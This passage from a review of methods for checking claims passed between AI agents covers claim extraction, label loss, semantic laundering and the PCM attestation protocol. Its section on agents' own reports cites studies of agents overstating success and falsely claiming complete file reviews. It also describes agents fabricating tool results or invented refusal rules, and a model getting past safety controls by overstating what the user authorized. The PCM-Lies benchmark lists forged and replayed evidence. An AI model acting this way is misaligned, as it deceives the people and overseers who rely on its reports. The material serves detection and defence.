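Hu recommends storing the status as structured data attached to the claim, where the monitor can read it directly. This resembles Cao and Dou's record, but another of Hu's tests shows that the format alone does not protect the status. Hu put the status in a JSON field and asked two models for an ordinary summary. Qwen2.5-7B preserved it in 85% to 88% of cases. Llama-3.1-8B preserved it in only 10%, although it had always done so when the status was written as prose. Cao and Dou's agents did better with JSON, perhaps because their instructions asked them to return the fields. It would be safer for the surrounding program to copy the status from one message to the next, so that no model can rewrite it.

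Most of Hu's monitors have 14 billion parameters or fewer, and one of the two hosted models, GPT-4o-mini, is old. Stronger models may handle labels better, but the results are still relevant to current systems because developers often give summarizing and memory work to small, cheap models.

### Repetition taken for confirmation

In the experiments above, the claim passed from one agent to the next in a single chain. In many systems, agents read several other agents' answers before revising their own, so the same claim can reach an agent by several routes. Jamshidi (2026) argues in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* that agents may then treat agreement as evidence of correctness. The error becomes harder to correct as more agents repeat it, even if it began with one agent.

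The paper mixes a mathematical model of this process with experiments on real language models. In the mathematical part, each agent has some probability of adopting a claim from another:

P = σ(β₁ × confidence − β₂ × disagreement + β₃ × influence).

Here σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the β values set how much each factor counts. An agent is more likely to adopt a claim if the sender is confident and well connected, and less likely if the two agents' answers differ. Jamshidi adds up these probabilities over all sender-receiver pairs and divides by the number of agents to get a "reproduction number", named after the measure that epidemiologists use for infections. In the model, a false claim spreads faster than it dies out if this number is above 1. Six agents who all read one another form 30 sender-receiver pairs, so if the probability is 0.2 for every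 pair, the number is 30 × 0.2 ÷ 6 = 1.

This number depends on the formula and its β values, and is not a count of agents that accepted a claim. The simulation makes a random draw with probability P to decide whether one agent's answer enters another's input, so P controls the simulation rather than describing what a model did with the text. The formula also has no term for whether the claim is false, so by this measure a correct answer from a confident, well-connected agent spreads as easily as a wrong one.

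The experiment used six agents based on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max. They answered 1,317 questions, many of which invite common misconceptions, over five rounds of reading and revising. Jamshidi reports that, of 85,022 claims from their answers, 77,293 were supported, 5,540 were hallucinated and 2,189 were unverifiable.

Without an attack, the hallucination rate fell slightly between the first round and the last, to 0.94 times its initial value. The rate rose by a factor of 1.12 when two of the agents made matching false claims, and by 1.28 when one agent introduced false claims at the start. The largest increase, a factor of 1.45, came from biasing the external verifier towards accepting unsupported claims. An error in a checker may do more damage than an error in an ordinary agent, because the other agents rely on the checker's verdict. A properly working verifier was the most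 useful single defence, reducing the hallucination rate under attack from 0.118 to 0.089.

Some of the paper's figures appear inconsistent, so they should be read with caution. Six agents answering 1,317 questions over five rounds would produce 39,510 answers in a single pass, but the paper reports 31,608 in total and also states that each configuration was repeated 100 times. For runs without an attack, it gives the reproduction number as 0.34 in one table and 0.04 in another. The attacks rank in the same order in both tables, so the ranking deserves more weight than the exact values.

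None of these comparisons isolates the effect of repetition. An experimenter could test it by showing agents the same false claim from either one colleague or three, and telling some of those who see three copies that all of them came from the same source. An agent that understood this should be no more convinced by three copies than by one. In practice, it would need a record of each copy's origin, because three copies of the research agent's message look much like three independent findings.

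### Does a claim gain standing by crossing an interface?

Losing labels and counting copies both make a claim more believable without adding evidence. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) give a general account of this in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*. They define semantic laundering as what happens when a weakly supported statement passes through a boundary, such as a tool call, and comes out with strong support, although no relevant reasoning took place in between. They count reasoning as relevant only if it brings in a new observation or a new, validated rule of inference.

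In the main example, an agent calls a tool named "risk expert", which only passes the question to another language model, and receives the answer "High risk". The surrounding program files this answer under tool results, together with database records and sensor readings, although it is a second model's opinion. In another example, one agent writes a claim, a second agent replies that the analysis is correct, and the program marks the claim as "validated".

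Romanchuk and Bondar present a theorem that such systems cannot avoid circular justification. It rests on three assumptions:

1. The system treats statements from agents and statements from tools as interchangeable.
2. It accepts every tool result as an observation, whatever the tool does.
3. Statements that a language model wrote can affect how much credence the system gives to other statements.

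In the proof, an agent makes a statement, and a tool containing another language model comments on it. By the second assumption, the system accepts the comment as an observation. By the third, the comment can raise the standing of the original statement. One model's output has then gained support from another model's output, with no observation of the world in the chain. Romanchuk and Bondar conclude that better models cannot solve the problem. They recommend that systems label each tool according to whether it observes the world, computes something from observations or generates text, and never count generated text as an observation.

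The argument is persuasive when the second model sees only the claim. A validating agent given just the sentence "Drug D cut relapse by 30%" cannot tell whether S says 30% or 10%. It would approve either figure about equally often, so its approval is not evidence that S supports the claim.

Despite the theorem, a second opinion can still support a claim if the validator approves true claims more often than false ones. The proof establishes that one model's statement can affect the standing of another's, and "circular" is too strong a word for that. Two human witnesses also both give testimony, and they can still corroborate each other. Suppose that 80% of an agent's claims are true, and that a validator approves 90% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones. Of every 100 claims, it approves 72 true and 6 false, so an approved claim has a 92% chance of being true. If it approved 90% of both,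 the chance would stay at 80%. Romanchuk and Bondar rule out this kind of support by definition, because they count only new observations and validated rules. Their argument therefore applies less to a validator that reads S before it answers, since S is evidence that the original message did not contain.

They also label a database query as an observation of the world, even though agents write to databases too. If the research agent saves "Drug D cut relapse by 30%" to a shared memory and the editing agent retrieves it, the query correctly returns what the database contains, but the content is still a sentence written by a model. The label has to be attached to the claim rather than to the tool, because the same tool may return both observations and generated text.

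Romanchuk and Bondar describe their result as architectural and offer no measurements. Hu's experiments partly test it. The authorization claims were treated as more authoritative when their labels disappeared, although nothing else about the evidence had changed. But Hu did not vary the interface. A direct test would give a model the same sentence once as a colleague's message and once as a tool result, and compare how often the model relied on it.

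In the Internet-Draft *Warrant Certificate Authorities (WCA)*, Bondar (2026) has since proposed a system of certificates for the data that agents obtain through tools. These would certify the source of the data, not its content. The writing agent could learn from a certificate that S came from a recognized trial registry, but not whether S supports the relapse claim.

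## Dividing a message into claims and stating what must be checked

Before a receiver can check whether S supports a message, it must work out what the message asserts. In prose, one sentence can contain several claims, and a caveat can come at the end of a paragraph. A checker (the program or model that decides whether a claim's evidence establishes it) needs each claim as a separate statement with its meaning intact.

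### Scoring a text by its atomic facts

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced the now common method of scoring model-written text by its atomic facts, which are short sentences that each convey one piece of information. Whole sentences were too coarse a unit, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences in the study mixed supported and unsupported information.

FActScore evaluated three systems on biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. A language model split each biography into atomic facts, annotators corrected the split, and other annotators looked for each fact in Wikipedia. A biography's score is the share of its atomic facts that Wikipedia supports, and a system's score is the average over its biographies, leaving out refusals. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. PerplexityAI attached citations to 36.0% of its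 supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones, so the presence of a citation was almost no help in judging whether a sentence was supported. These systems are long out of date, but the finding about citations still matters for agents that cite sources.

Annotation cost $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built automatic scorers. The best one for each system came within two percentage points of the human score. That score is an average, so wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected facts cancel out. ChatGPT was better than a smaller model at judging individual facts but often gave a worse average, because most of its errors were in the same direction. A receiving agent acts on individual claims, so an accurate average is little help to it.

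The score also relies on the assumptions that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source's statements neither conflict nor overlap. Biographies checked against Wikipedia come fairly close to meeting these assumptions, but the Drug D message does not. If records confirmed the fetch and Dr Lee's approval, the message would score 67%, even though the unsupported claim is the one that patients might act on, so the receiver needs a verdict on each claim instead of a percentage.

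### How Claimify extracts claims

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a tool that extracts claims from a model's answer. A program splits the answer into sentences and adds context to each, such as the user's question, neighbouring sentences and headings. A language model then processes each sentence in three stages.

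In the selection stage, the model discards sentences that contain nothing verifiable and trims unverifiable parts from the rest. In the disambiguation stage, it looks for words with an unclear reference, such as "they" or "next year", and for grammar that allows two readings. For example, "Drugs D and E reduced relapse and insomnia" could mean that both drugs reduced both conditions or that each drug reduced one. If the context would lead most readers to the same interpretation, the model rewrites the sentence to make that interpretation explicit. Otherwise, Claimify sets the whole sentence aside. In the decomposition stage, the model splits the sentence into standalone claims and puts context that it inferred in square brackets.

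Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with three other extractors on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot, running all four with GPT-4o. They measured how many claims follow from the original text and how many of its verifiable details the claims capture. They also tested whether missing context changes the result of checking a claim. For example, if John Smith supported government regulation in a podcast about electric vehicles, the claim "John Smith supports government regulations" might fail a check because he opposes regulating AI. To find such cases, a model rewrote each claim with as much context as possible, and a program searched the web for evidence on both versions and compared the verdicts.

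| Extractor | Claims that follow from the text | Verifiable details captured | Claims whose verdict differed with full context (Google Search) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 11.5% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 11.9% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 12.5% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 13.0% |

Context changed the verdict for more than one in ten claims from every extractor. Some of these changes may reflect different search results rather than lost meaning. Matching verdicts can also hide an error. Metropolitansky and Larson give the hypothetical example of the claim "Miller has been described as an architect", taken from a sentence about the architect of an immigration policy. A search might confirm it with a page about a building architect of the same name.

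VeriScore had the highest share of claims that follow from the text, but it missed 44% of the verifiable details. This is dangerous in a pipeline, because a claim that the extractor skips stays in the message and the next agent may treat it as true. The same goes for sentences that Claimify sets aside. A checker for agent messages should report such sentences as unproven, meaning that the evidence does not settle whether they are true, rather than omit them.

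Manual checks of other extractors found few serious distortions. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, a 2026 comparison of ways to estimate a model's uncertainty, two of the researchers read 410 extracted claims. One claim misstated the original text, and 13 were unclear without that text. *VetScore* (2026), which evaluates answers to veterinary questions, reports problems in 11 of 120 passages, including five slight changes of meaning.

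### The example message as a list of claims

Suppose the research agent sent the Drug D message on 5 October 2026. All three sentences assert something, so all three pass selection, and each makes one main claim. The extractor then replaces the words that depend on context. "I" becomes the research agent, "today" becomes 5 October 2026, and "S" becomes the report's full identifier. "Publication" is ambiguous because Dr Lee might have approved either the health article or the release of the trial report. If the agents' earlier messages concern only the article, the extractor can add "of the health article" in brackets.

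The relapse sentence has no qualifier to preserve. An extractor that has seen S might add "among patients who completed treatment", which would make the claim correct. But then the checker would approve a sentence that the research agent never sent, and the writing agent would still use the unrestricted one. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) guards against this by instructing the extracting model to copy claims exactly, even if they look wrong. Strict copying leaves pronouns unresolved, so it makes sense to store the original words next to the clarified claim. The extraction format in *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) similarly records an identifier, a type and a span of text for each claim.

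Finally, the extractor links each claim to its citation. The citation "(source S)" belongs to the relapse claim. The second sentence mentions S as the source that was fetched, but S is not evidence that the fetch took place.

| Words in the message | Claim to check | Cited evidence | Evidence that could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Drug D cut relapse by 30% (source S)" | Drug D cut relapse by 30% | S | The text of S |
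| "I fetched S today" | [The research agent] fetched S on [5 October 2026] | None | A record of the fetch |
| "Dr Lee approved publication" | Dr Lee approved publication [of the article on Drug D] | None | A record of Dr Lee's decision |

The link to S shows only that the sender cited S. Similarly, Wang and colleagues call a link a "candidate" when content may have passed along it from a source to a claim but no record shows whether the source supports the claim.

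### How splitting changes the verdict

Suppose an agent writes, "Among patients who completed treatment, Drug D cut relapse by 30%," and the source, S, supports this. If the extractor drops the opening phrase, the checker will reject the sentence even though it is accurate.

Splitting too finely can have the opposite effect. S contradicts the sentence "Drug D cut relapse by 30% among all patients", but an extractor might divide it into these three claims:

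1. Drug D cut relapse.
2. The trial found a 30% reduction in relapse.
3. The trial measured relapse among all patients.

S supports each of these claims. The error was in pairing the figure with the group of patients, and no single claim now contains that pairing. A number must therefore stay in the same claim as its unit, population, comparison and period.

*CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) uses rules to catch bad splits. Its program checks for claims that still join two assertions, near-duplicates, and missing names, dates and numbers. Every name, date and number must survive the split, because losing one can reverse a verdict. On news text, the first attempts of four models preserved 82% to 95% of them on average. The program also replaces stray pronouns, so that "He received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921" becomes a claim about Albert Einstein. If the rules cannot repair a split,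 the program prompts the model to try again, but in about 4% of examples in one test set this introduced new compound claims. The rules would miss the loss of "among patients who completed treatment", because the phrase contains no name, date or number.

Splitting a claim too much or too little can lead to a wrong verdict, and *QuanTemp* (2024), a benchmark of claims about quantities, gives examples of both. Splitting also has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson note that a claim about a plastic bag ban in California could be split until one of the pieces is "California exists". A workable rule is to split a sentence when its parts need different evidence or could receive different verdicts, but to keep each condition with the statement it limits.

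Researchers disagree on whether splitting makes verdicts more accurate. In *MiniCheck* (2024), it made almost no difference to GPT-4 and had mixed effects on specialized fact-checking models, while multiplying the cost by two to four. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, argue that the benefit depends on giving each part its own evidence. They split complex rumours from Twitter and had annotators select evidence and a label (true, false or unverified) for each part. A language model then judged the whole rumour. Its F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, was 0.564 without splitting. When the model was given the correct label for each part, F1 rose to 0.627 if each part also came with its own evidence, but only to 0.587 if all the evidence was repeated for every part.

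With matched evidence but no labels, however, the score fell to 0.549, below the result for unsplit claims. With model-predicted labels, it was 0.596, but it varied so much between runs that the gain is uncertain. Much of the improvement therefore came from the correct labels, which a working system would not have.

A receiver still has reason to split a message into claims, because it needs to know which claim failed. It should also keep the verdicts separate. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) counts a statement as supported only if all its parts are. This rule is safe, but it would reject the whole Drug D message for one bad claim. Tran and colleagues take the majority verdict in their fact-checking test. Under that rule, the message would pass despite its unsupported relapse figure, because the fetch and the approval are confirmed.

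### Sorting claims by what could establish them

Sorting claims by the evidence that could establish them is more useful than sorting them by subject, because it tells a checker where to look. Extractors often label claims by subject. The format in *To Call or Not to Call*, for example, distinguishes factual, numerical, historical and definitional claims. "I fetched S today" and "Drug D is a tablet" would both count as factual, although checking the first requires a log and checking the second requires a document.

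Distinguishing action claims from document claims already does this. The best evidence for an action claim is a record that the agent making the claim could not write. Two other kinds of claim are harder to check.

**Inferences** combine several premises. From S, an agent might conclude that treating 1,000 patients with Drug D would prevent 20 relapses. The trial's relapse rates for all patients, 20% and 18%, differ by 20 per 1,000. The conclusion also assumes that the new patients resemble those in the trial, and S may not describe them. A checker should check each premise and then the step from the premises to the conclusion. If it only searched for a document stating "20 relapses", it would find none and might reject a reasonable inference.

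**Judgements and forecasts** include "Drug D is worth its side effects" and "Regulators will approve Drug D next year". No single source can establish either claim, but the checker can verify the facts behind them and any attribution. "Dr Lee expects approval next year" is a claim about what Dr Lee expects, so a statement from her could support it without settling whether approval will come. Attributions are easy to lose. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported statements from PerplexityAI and classed five as subjective, often because the system had copied an opinion from Wikipedia as if it were fact.

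### A closed list of claim types or open text

Ghosh's protocol, PCM, avoids extraction by having the sender fill in a form. The form allows four types of claim: that tests passed, that a person approved something, that the agent reached a host, or that it wrote a file. Each type has an exact rule for deciding whether the evidence proves the claim. Anyone who adds a type must specify its fields, write a rule for each possible result and supply test cases.

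Exact rules make the results repeatable. Two independently written checkers agreed on all 926 messages in Ghosh's benchmark, and each check took about a millisecond. PCM accepted only 10 of the 712 false messages. In all ten, the evidence recorded something that had happened but that a later event had undone. However, Ghosh designed both the protocol and the benchmark. The benchmark's evidence came from test runs, web requests, file writes and approvals, so the results don't show how well PCM handles document claims.

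PCM has no type for "Drug D cut relapse by 30%". The research agent could put that sentence in the message's free-text part, where no rule would check it. "I fetched S today" would become a claim that the agent reached a particular host, without the document or the date.

*ProvenanceGuard* (Alvarez, Rajan and colleagues, 2026) accepts open text instead. It splits an agent's answer into claims, keeping numbers, units and any source that the answer names. It then selects the tool output most likely to support each claim and uses trained models to estimate whether it does. This approach can handle the relapse figure and claims that nobody anticipated, but it makes more mistakes. In a test on 361 claims from medical agents, it blocked 138 of 139 bad claims but also about 67 of 222 good ones, calculated from the reported rates. A less strict threshold would let more good claims through but might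 also admit more bad ones.

A receiver can combine the two designs by applying exact rules to action claims and a model's judgement to document claims. The receiver, not the sender, should choose the method for each claim, because a dishonest sender might write "Dr Lee approved publication" as prose to avoid the stricter rule.

### What a check on cited evidence must establish

When a claim cites evidence, there are seven conditions to check. Computation can settle some, while others need judgement from a person or a model.

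| Condition | How it might fail for Drug D | How to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The source exists | No trial report has S's identifier | Computation: look up the identifier |
| It is the version the agent read | The agent read a draft, and the checker opens the final report | Computation, if someone saved a copy or hash at the time |
| It supports the claim as worded | S reports 30% only for patients who completed treatment | Judgement, though a program can compare numbers and names |
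| It is the source named | The figure came from a press release, not from S | Judgement to find the supporting source, then computation to compare identifiers |
| It is still current | The journal has retracted S | Computation where a register lists retractions and corrections; otherwise judgement |
| Contrary evidence was not left out | The message omits the 10% figure or a later trial that found no effect | Judgement, with searches to help |
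| Apparently separate sources are independent | Two news articles both repeat S | Judgement, though a program can find copied text and shared citations |

Existence and version should come first, because there is no point in judging whether the wrong document supports a claim.

A claim can have support somewhere in the available evidence but not in the source the sender named. Alvarez and colleagues give the example of an answer that attributes a mortality finding to a patient's chart when it came from a clinical trial abstract. A checker that pools all the documents would approve the claim. Their system identified the right source for 85.8% of the eligible claims in the main test. In a harder test with many similar sources, it got both the source and its relation to the claim right only 22.9% of the time.

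Even with excellent records, a receiver will find it hard to check whether a claim is still current and whether the sender has omitted evidence. According to Ghosh, PCM can show that an event happened but not that its result still holds, and it cannot show that something did not happen, because the sender chooses which records to disclose. Citations have the same weakness. If the research agent cites S and ignores a later trial, even a perfect check of S will not reveal that trial. The receiver has to search for contrary evidence itself, and finding none does not prove that none exists.

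For the relapse claim, the contrary evidence is in S, so the checker needs to read more than the passage that contains "30%". Alvarez and colleagues' system shortens the source to the parts relevant to the claim. By default, the shortened text and the claim together are limited to 512 tokens (a few hundred words). This reduces distraction but could cut out the figure for all patients.

Independence matters because two articles that repeat S add nothing to it, as with copied messages between agents. Two analyses of the same trial add a little, since one may catch a calculation error in the other, but both would inherit any mislabelled patient files. A program can follow the citations back to a common origin if the articles name it. If they rely on the same unpublished data without saying so, the checker may be unable to discover the connection from the texts.

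## Claims about what an agent did or was allowed to do

Checking a claim such as "I fetched S today" or "Dr Lee approved publication" requires a record that the research agent could not have written, because agents often misreport their own work.

### How often agents misreport their work

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with the records of what the agents had done. In 162 reports (37%), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the records established. Of 339 claims that agents withdrew or corrected after users challenged them, 69% overstated success. One agent changed a program's database setup and reported that the missing tables would now exist. It had made the change, but the new routine skipped every instruction because each began with a comment, so the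 user got the same errors as before.

Agents also overstate how much they have read. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to review sets of files. A file counted as opened if at least one line unique to it reached the model. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 53% of those runs, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review in its report, and in another 27% it did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that opened every file.

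According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, OpenAI found a much lower rate of misconduct, about 0.25% of its employees' coding tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol. That figure covers several kinds of misconduct, such as inventing research results or uploading sensitive data without permission, but only cases that a user would strongly object to. Yang and colleagues counted any unsupported claim about the work, so the two rates don't conflict.

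How a tool fails strongly affects whether a model makes something up. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and Paturi (2026) gave a model 1,024 tasks in which the tool always returned something unusable. In 14% of responses, the model either stated a value that the tool had not supplied or declined by citing an invented rule or limitation. This never happened when the tool's status was "error", but the rate reached 45% when the status was "ok" and the value was missing, corrupted or out of date. The research agent would have been in this riskier situation if the server had returned an empty page for S with an "ok" status.

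Fabrication can be worse when an agent has no tools at all. In a test of an assistant for metal 3D printing, *AgentAM* (2026) reports that the model wrote out a fake tool call in 80% of 725 runs without tools. It also invented a result in 17.5% of runs, and it never wrote that the tools were unavailable. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes agents that failed to download a file, made up its content, saved it under the expected name and reported success. A receiver that checked only whether the file existed would not have detected the fabrication.

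Anthropic's September 2026 system card (a developer's published report on a model's testing) states that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than earlier models to falsely claim to have completed a task. The card also describes rare cases in which the model got around safety controls, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. A false claim that "Dr Lee approved publication" would overstate authorization in the same way.

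Another model can check for such errors by comparing the report with the agent's transcript. Yang and colleagues built such a detector on GPT-6 Astra. On 419 reports, it scored 93% on a measure that gives faithful and unfaithful reports equal weight, about 13 percentage points higher than the same model when it was just asked to find unfaithful claims. This looks useful within one company, but the writing agent belongs to a different organization and normally has no access to the research agent's transcript. If the research agent's own software supplied the transcript, the writing agent would again have to trust the sender.

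### Records that the agent cannot write

Ghosh's protocol, Proof-Carrying Messages (PCM), has a separate service keep the record. This service, the attesting signer, runs outside the agent's control, for example on another machine, and holds all the signing keys. A message with an action claim comes about as follows:

1. Before each tool call, the agent submits the call to the signer. The signer allows it, flags it, refuses it or asks a person, and records the decision.
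2. Either the agent or a separate program, called an executor, runs the tool and reports the result to the signer.
3. The signer adds each decision, result and approval to the end of a log.
4. The agent writes its message, attaches the records that support its claims and asks the signer to sign all of it. The signer refuses if the message names a different agent as the sender.
5. The receiver checks the signature, the records and the claims, using public keys that it already holds. It does not have to contact the signer.

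A self-report is a record whose content was controlled by the agent making the claim, such as a result the agent reported. An attested record is written by another party. Examples are a result from the executor, a person's approval, and a report from a network monitor that tracks which servers the agent connects to. The signer labels each result according to who submitted it over an authenticated connection, so an agent can't change the label by writing "attested" in its own report.

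The log is append-only, meaning that the signer may add records but not change or remove old ones. A structure called a Merkle tree exposes violations. Suppose the log contains nine records. The signer hashes each record and then hashes neighboring results together, so the first eight records yield four hashes, then two, then one. The signer combines that last hash with the hash of the ninth record to get the root hash, and signs the root together with the number of records. Changing any record would change the root.

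An inclusion proof shows that a particular record is in the log without revealing the others. To prove that record 4 is in a log of nine records, the sender supplies the record and four hashes: those for record 3, for records 1 and 2 together, for records 5 to 8 together, and for record 9. The receiver combines them in order and compares the result with the signed root. Each of the first eight records needs four hashes, and the ninth needs one. The number of hashes grows slowly with the size of the log, so a proof for a log of a million records needs at most 20.

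The log also hides the arguments of each tool call, such as the address to fetch, by storing a keyed hash of them instead. The agent can later reveal the arguments of a chosen call, and the receiver can check them against the hash.

### Proven, unproven and failed

PCM has rules for classifying each of its four types of claim as proven, unproven or failed. A claim is proven if an attested record establishes it, and unproven if the evidence is missing or inconclusive. It has failed if it is malformed, if the evidence is invalid, or if no record in the evidence matches it. The table gives the main rule for proof and one example of each of the other two results.

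| Claim | Proven if | Unproven if, for example | Failed if, for example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests passed | An executor ran exactly the stated test command and it succeeded | Only the agent reported the result | The executor recorded a failure |
| A person approved a call | Three linked records show who approved which call | The records do not reveal whether the approval covers the present request | Another AI agent gave the approval |
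| The agent reached a host | An executor's request to that host succeeded, or a network monitor saw a connection | The monitor saw only an attempt to connect | The records concern a different host |
| The agent wrote a file | An executor wrote a file with the stated location and content hash | The record gives only part of the file's location | The content hash is different |

A message with a failed claim gets the verdict "reject". If nothing failed but a claim is unproven, the verdict is "accept-unproven", and the receiver should treat the claim as only the sender's word. A receiver that treats unproven claims as proven loses most of the protection, because an agent whose tests failed can leave out the record of the failure, which makes its claim unproven instead of failed.

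A malformed claim fails the check with or without evidence. For example, a claim that names the command "pytest || true" fails because that command reports success whether or not the tests pass.

PCM can also provide some evidence for "I fetched S today". The PCM claim covers only the host, but if the agent reveals the arguments of the fetch, the receiver can read the full address and the time in the attached record. The receiver itself would have to check that they match the agent's statement.

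### Working through "Dr Lee approved publication"

Suppose that the research agent calls a publishing tool, and the signer's policy requires a person's consent. The signer then writes three records:

- **The decision.** The agent has named the call "publish-7". The record contains that name, the tool, the keyed hash of the arguments, the ruling "ask a person" and a decision number.
- **The request for approval.** This contains the decision number and a new approval number.
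- **The approval.** This contains the approval number, the name "publish-7", the answer "approve" and the identity of whoever answered.

In its message to the writing agent, the research agent claims that Dr Lee approved "publish-7" and attaches all three records. The checker first confirms that the answer came from the account that the signer's settings assign to Dr Lee. An answer doesn't count if it comes from an AI agent or from the person whose agent made the call, so if the research agent worked for Dr Lee, somebody else would have to approve. The checker then uses the approval number to find the request, and the decision number in the request to find the decision, which shows the tool that Dr Lee was asked about.

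The approval record alone is not enough because the agent chooses the names of its calls. The agent could name a harmless file-reading call "publication-approved", get Dr Lee's consent to read the file, and present that as consent to publish. An early draft of PCM would have marked such a claim as proven.

Dr Lee may have approved the right tool but not the request that the research agent is now making. In Ghosh's tests, an agent used the approval of a $5 refund to support a request for $50, and a receiver that relied only on the verdict accepted it. PCM therefore added a check that the approval covers the request. The approved tool must be the one that this kind of request corresponds to, and the approved arguments must equal those in the request.

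The protection this gives depends on what the arguments contain. Suppose Dr Lee approved an article that said "among patients who completed treatment", and the research agent then deleted those words. If the arguments include a hash of the article's text, the old and new values differ and the claim fails. If they include only the title, the values match and the claim is proven, although Dr Lee never saw the new wording. The same approval would also cover a second identical request, so a one-time approval needs a unique request number.

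Dr Lee can instead approve a grant, which is a signed permission to make one kind of request within stated limits for up to 24 hours. For example, she might allow the research agent to request publication of articles about Drug D until six o'clock. If the grant allows delegation, the agent can pass on the same permission or a narrower one to another agent. Her approval covers a request if the chain of grants behind it starts with the one created by that approval.

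Agents cannot pass on evidence for the other claim types in the same way. PCM accepts only records from the sender's own session, so when the writing agent messages the editing agent, it could not attach the research agent's test or fetch records to its own claims.

### The PCM-Lies benchmark

Ghosh's benchmark, PCM-Lies, contains 926 messages, of which 712 are lies in 16 classes. Four classes concern content, such as an event that never happened or a failed test reported as a pass. Seven involve false evidence, reused evidence or repeated messages, and four involve false authority, such as expired or widened grants. The last class uses misleading spellings, for example of network addresses. The other 214 messages are honest messages with and without their evidence, true claims backed only by self-reports, and true claims in unusual spellings.

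For comparison, Ghosh wrote programs that model what a receiver can check under other protocols. In the plain A2A model, the receiver checks nothing. RFC 9421 with replay checks is the signature scheme described earlier, plus a record of past messages to detect repeats.

SCITT is a set of internet standards for recording signed statements about products, such as software, in an append-only log. The log issues a receipt proving that it contains the statement. AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol, uses signed mandates that state who authorized a purchase, within what limits and until when.

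The table shows how many lies each receiver accepted.

| What the lie concerned | Lies | Plain A2A | RFC 9421 with replay checks | SCITT receipts | AP2 mandates | PCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim | 192 | 192 | 192 | 182 | 146 | 0 |
| The evidence | 265 | 265 | 265 | 113 | 208 | 0 |
| Authority | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 21 | 0 |
| Delivery, such as a repeated message | 50 | 50 | 20 | 50 | 36 | 0 |
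| Spelling or encoding | 96 | 96 | 96 | 96 | 83 | 0 |
| The message as a whole | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Events later undone | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Total** | **712** | **712** | **682** | **550** | **504** | **10** |

RFC 9421 caught 30 of the repeated messages and nothing else. SCITT caught many forged or altered records, but it has no rule for deciding whether a record supports a claim. For example, an agent could attach a genuine record of reading a file to the claim that the tests passed. AP2 caught most of the false claims of authority but accepted all 450 lies about tests, hosts and files, because no mandate covers those subjects. Ghosh notes that AP2 rejected 63 other lies only because the dataset lacked values that the model needed, so the true number of lies it accepts could be as high as 567.

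A receiver that accepted a message only if it passed all three checks (AP2, SCITT and RFC 9421) still accepted 365 of the lies (51%) and rejected 16 of the 83 honest messages.

PCM rejected 626 lies and marked another 76 as accept-unproven. A receiver that acted on unproven claims would have accepted 86 lies instead of 10.

Ghosh had set four hypotheses before the first run, and two of them failed:

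- **PCM would accept no lies.** It accepted ten. In five, a test suite passed, the code changed and the suite failed, but the sender cited the earlier pass. In the other five, the agent wrote a file twice and cited the first version.
- **PCM would prove at least 99% of honest claims with attested evidence.** It proved 76 of 78, or 97.4%. The two exceptions were requests to which the server answered "404", meaning that it could not find the page. The agent had reached the host, but the log recorded the request as an error.
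- **Claims backed only by self-reports would all be unproven.** This held for all 72.
- **Two independently written checkers would always agree.** They did.

PCM was also strict with true claims in unusual spellings. It accepted 5 of 35, marked 12 as unproven and rejected 18.

Ghosh designed both PCM and the benchmark, and modeled the rival protocols from their published specifications instead of running their software. The lies in the benchmark concern the four subjects for which PCM has rules, and AP2 was never meant to check whether tests passed. The comparison is good evidence that current protocols don't check claims about actions, but weaker evidence of how well PCM would handle lies devised by someone else.

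The figure of ten also comes from a second run, after Ghosh had changed the rules. In the first run, PCM accepted 23 of 687 lies, and 13 of those did not involve events later undone. Ghosh added 47 messages to test the changes before running the benchmark again. This is a sensible way to improve a protocol, but the final score partly reflects cases that Ghosh had already seen. An outside team with a new set of lies would provide a better test.

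### What a proof leaves open

A receiver using the current version of PCM can guard against out-of-date evidence in three ways. It can refuse evidence whose oldest record is more than a set time, such as five minutes, older than the message. If it knows when the code last changed, it can refuse any test result from before then. If it holds the file in question, it can hash the file and compare the result with the claim. A match rules out a later change.

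Ghosh has designed two further remedies for a later version. In one, the sender must disclose every record of its session from the cited event to the moment of sending. The signer adds the hash of the latest record to the message, and each record contains the hash of the one before, so the sender cannot omit a later failure. The disclosure takes about a kilobyte per record. It would not show whether the same tests failed in a different session or whether another program changed the file.

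The other remedy ties a result to what the executor worked on. For a test, the executor would copy one version of the code into a fresh folder that the agent can't alter, run the tests there and record the version's identifier. The receiver would compare this identifier with that of the version it is about to use. For a file write, the executor would read the file back afterward and record its hash.

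Neither design has rules for an approval that Dr Lee later withdraws. PCM cannot revoke a grant before it expires, so grants from a person last at most 24 hours.

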